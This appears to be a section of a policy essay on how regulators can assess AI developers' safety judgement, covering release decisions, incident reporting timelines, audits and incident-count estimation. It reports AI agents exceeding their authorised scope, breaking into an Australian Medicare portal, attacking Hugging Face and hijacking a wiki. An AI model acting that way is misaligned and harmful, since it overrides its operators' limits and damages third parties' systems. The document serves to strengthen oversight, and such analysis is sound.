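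The American position may change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### Comparing the framework with the decisions

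A safety framework on its own is weak evidence of good judgement, because a company could adapt METR's template in a week. An examiner can learn more by comparing the framework with what the company did. She can list every commitment of the form "if a test shows this, we will do that", find the occasions when the condition was met or nearly met, and read the records of what happened next.

The near misses deserve most of her time. Suppose a framework restricts access to any model that solves more than 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It should score about 10% with one attempt per task, which is below the threshold, but about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five. Either number of attempts might be defensible. But if staff ran five, saw the result and then decided that a single attempt was more realistic, they did what Bank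 A did with its property losses.

The examiner can therefore ask when staff chose the number of attempts and whether every result reached the person who approved the release. She can also ask why one attempt was a realistic test, since a determined attacker would presumably try more than once. She needs internal records to check the answers, because published frameworks and test summaries can show that a company contradicted itself but seldom show which results it left out.

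### One release, from test to decision

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed an account that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI deserves credit for this. An unwelcome result reached someone who could act on it, and they gave up a planned product. Like a bank's decisions to refuse proposals, this decision is good evidence of judgement because the company lost something by making it.

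The decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence of good judgement because it came after two months of bad publicity about OpenAI's agents, when even a careless company might have held back. Suppose a company with good judgement would shelve such a model 80% of the time, whether or not there was a scandal, while one with weak judgement would do so 10% of the time in quiet times and 40% of the time during a scandal. An observer who initially thought good and weak judgement equally likely should raise the probability of good judgement to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, after a decision made in quiet times, but only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after one made during a scandal.

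Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said that companies' warnings about the dangers of their own models could be part of their marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Marketing is a poor explanation in this case, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The public knows the test result and the decision but little about the steps between them. An examiner would want to see the pass mark, the date staff set it, the first draft of the recommendation, any objections, and the name of whoever made the decision. She should also ask how the model OpenAI was already selling had scored on the same test. If it had scored much better, OpenAI probably applied a consistent standard. If it had scored about as badly, either OpenAI had raised its standard or the scandal had influenced the decision, and she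 would want to know what OpenAI planned to do about the older model.

Shelving a release also leaves some danger, because unreleased models can do harm, as they did at Hugging Face. The examiner should find out whether staff can still run GPT-6.1 Astra internally and, if so, with which tools and under whose supervision.

The supervisor should also follow at least one release that went ahead, and choose it herself, because companies are happy to discuss the products they held back.

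### How fast a developer finds and reports incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes its dates from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

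| Interval, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| Break-in (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | 54 days at most |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Email to the agency taking the portal offline (15 September) | 5 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office learning of it (19 September) | 9 days |

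The first two intervals measure different abilities. OpenAI took weeks to find the break-in, but it did find it, in a review of billions of agent runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not written, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's continuing search costs more than $500,000 a day, and the company has notified over 100 organisations, according to the same report. A supervisor who punished OpenAI for the number of incidents it discloses would discourage the search.

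OpenAI's four-week delay in telling Services Australia is harder to excuse. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. But OpenAI knew from the start that the agency's portal had a flaw, and the agency needed to know that first. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted as quickly as it later did, the portal would have gone offline in mid-August instead of mid-September. During that month, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. When OpenAI did write, it used an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency did not notice the message for about 36 hours.

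OpenAI probably missed no deadline in the new AI laws. Nobody had died or been injured, the company found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia was still considering whether to make reporting compulsory. Twenty-nine days is still slow compared with other deadlines. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model, and New York will allow three.

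One late report could be an accident, so an examiner would look at other reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company also said, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

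The missing standard explains only some of the unevenness, since a company can decide for itself to warn the owner of a system its model has broken into. These cases suggest that OpenAI had no settled rule about whom to tell and when. They don't show whether anyone deliberately hid the Medicare breach. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon apologised and promised immediate notification in future. A supervisor can test that promise by checking how quickly OpenAI sends its next ten notices.

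### Who can stop a release

Every large developer can produce a chart of who approves a release, but the authority to block one may not exist in practice if nobody has ever used it. An examiner learns more by asking who has stopped or delayed a release, who tried and failed, and what happened to those people's careers.

She should ask the same questions about tests and training, because a company can do harm without releasing anything. At OpenAI, the people on call after an alarm in late June advised that a test did not need to stop, and the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The leaders who handled another alarm shortly before the attack lacked information that colleagues had had for weeks. So she needs to know what information reaches the person who can stop the work, and how quickly. As an exercise, she could plant a convincing false alarm on a Friday evening and time how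 long it takes somebody to pause the work or show that the alarm is false.

Under the White House Accord, a board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors report, but this duty is weaker than a right to halt a release. A committee that meets every few months cannot stop a release scheduled between meetings unless someone has agreed to hold it until the committee meets.

Employees who cannot stop a release may still be able to report their concerns to the AI Office. It has a channel through which staff and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A report might save an examiner weeks of reading, but it might also come from somebody with a grudge, so she should treat it as a reason to look at particular documents, not as a finding.

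### Whether commitments change when they become costly

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped this unconditional promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also introduced regular risk reports and a published plan for its safety work.

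A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But the promise now binds Anthropic least in a close race, when developers seldom have a significant lead and are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead.

The change resembles Bank A raising a lending limit before reaching it, though Anthropic changed its policy in public, where critics could object. It also counts in Anthropic's favour that it later stopped changing its models' training exercises for about a month in the spring and halted outside cybersecurity tests in the summer, when no promise required it to. A company that drops a pledge to pause may therefore still pause.

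The change is some evidence that Anthropic's commitments can give way under competition, and an examiner could find out how much. She would check whether the argument about competitors appears in papers written before anyone at the company expected a model that the old promise might have stopped. If it first appears later, the cost of keeping the promise probably drove the change. She would also consider whether legal caution explains it. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise developers that do not follow their frameworks, and a cautious lawyer would advise removing any promise the company might not keep.

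One change cannot reveal a pattern, but a longer history might. Suppose that a developer has loosened its framework five times in four years and was close to one of its own thresholds for a quarter of that period. If the timing were unrelated to the thresholds, the chance that at least four of the five changes fell in those close periods would be

5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 1.6%

A supervisor who found such a pattern would have good reason to give the developer's current promises little weight. She should decide what counts as "close" before she looks at the dates, because otherwise she could find a pattern in almost any history.

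### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Public agencies do not have enough staff to do all this, so outside auditors will do much of it. How far a supervisor can rely on these auditors depends on who pays them, what they can see and who reads their conclusions.

| Outsider | Who chooses and pays | What they can see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed under the EU AI Act | The Commission chooses and presumably pays | Potentially everything an employee can reach | The Commission |
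| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer chooses and presumably pays | The controls and monitoring, as far as the developer allows | A committee of the developer's board |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI in August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to the visit. METR took no fee but did accept free use of models | Records of about 1,300 agents, over six days | The public, after OpenAI could remove confidential details |

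An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer can replace it. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, though it may exclude many of the few people who know how to test these models. The accord has no comparable rule. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited audits and would gain if accreditation became compulsory.

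Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditing and certification, though neither was in force in 2026. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would give developers a strong reason to submit to scrutiny, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, unless the state withdrew approval from certifiers whose judgements turned out badly.

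According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator works alongside staff and can see decisions while people are still making them. At OpenAI, someone who read the internal incident channel every morning might have connected the first sighting of the agents' message board with the later alarms.

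American bank agencies have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, and they rotate them partly because people who share an office for a year tend to adopt its assumptions. An evaluator embedded at an AI company is in a weaker position, since the company can end the arrangement. It would help if several developers paid into a common fund that hired the evaluators. The contract should let an evaluator read release papers in draft and attend the meeting that approves them. Most importantly, she should be free to send a serious concern to a regulator and to the board on the same day, without asking permission, because an evaluator who may speak only to the managers she is evaluating is closer to a consultant.

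### When to tighten oversight and when to relax it

Before relaxing its oversight of a developer that has had no disaster, or has even reported no incidents, a supervisor needs to know how many incidents the developer misses. The supervisor can estimate this with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search the same records independently. If the company's team finds *n*₁ incidents, the outside team finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total number of incidents is *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*.

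| Company finds | Outsiders find | On both lists | Estimated total | Probably missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 12 |

In the top row, the company had already found eight of the outsiders' ten incidents, so it seems to catch about 80% of incidents, and the 12 it found suggest a total of about 15. In the bottom row, it seems to catch only about 40%. Both companies would report 12 incidents, but only the first has earned lighter supervision. This method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, which is likely when both teams rely on similar AI monitors. Planting a few artificial incidents of different kinds would give the supervisor some idea of how serious this problem is.

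Several findings would justify closer oversight even if nobody had been harmed: outsiders keep discovering break-ins before the developer does, the developer takes longer than five days to warn the people affected, it approved a release without a relevant test result, or it loosened a promise shortly before the promise would have applied. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, so the supervisor should first give the developer a short deadline to explain, then check more often if the explanation is poor. In Europe, if the fault leaves a systemic risk in place and the developer offers commitments to reduce it, Article 93 also lets the Commission make those commitments binding.

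To earn lighter oversight, a developer should have to do well on the same measures. It might need to catch at least 80% of incidents in two independent searches, warn the owners of affected systems within five days in nine cases out of ten, and produce complete records for three releases that the supervisor picks without notice. The supervisor should also want to see one occasion, real or in an exercise, when somebody stopped work and the company backed them. These figures are guesses that a regulator would need to adjust after trying them. Publishing them in advance would at least prevent a supervisor from inventing a new objection each time a developer answered the old ones.

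Banks can wait 18 months for a review, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. It would be better to review developers every six months, and also before they release a much more capable model. Lighter oversight should mean fewer document requests and less frequent searches of the records. The developer should still report incidents just as quickly, because without those reports the supervisor would not know when to tighten oversight again.
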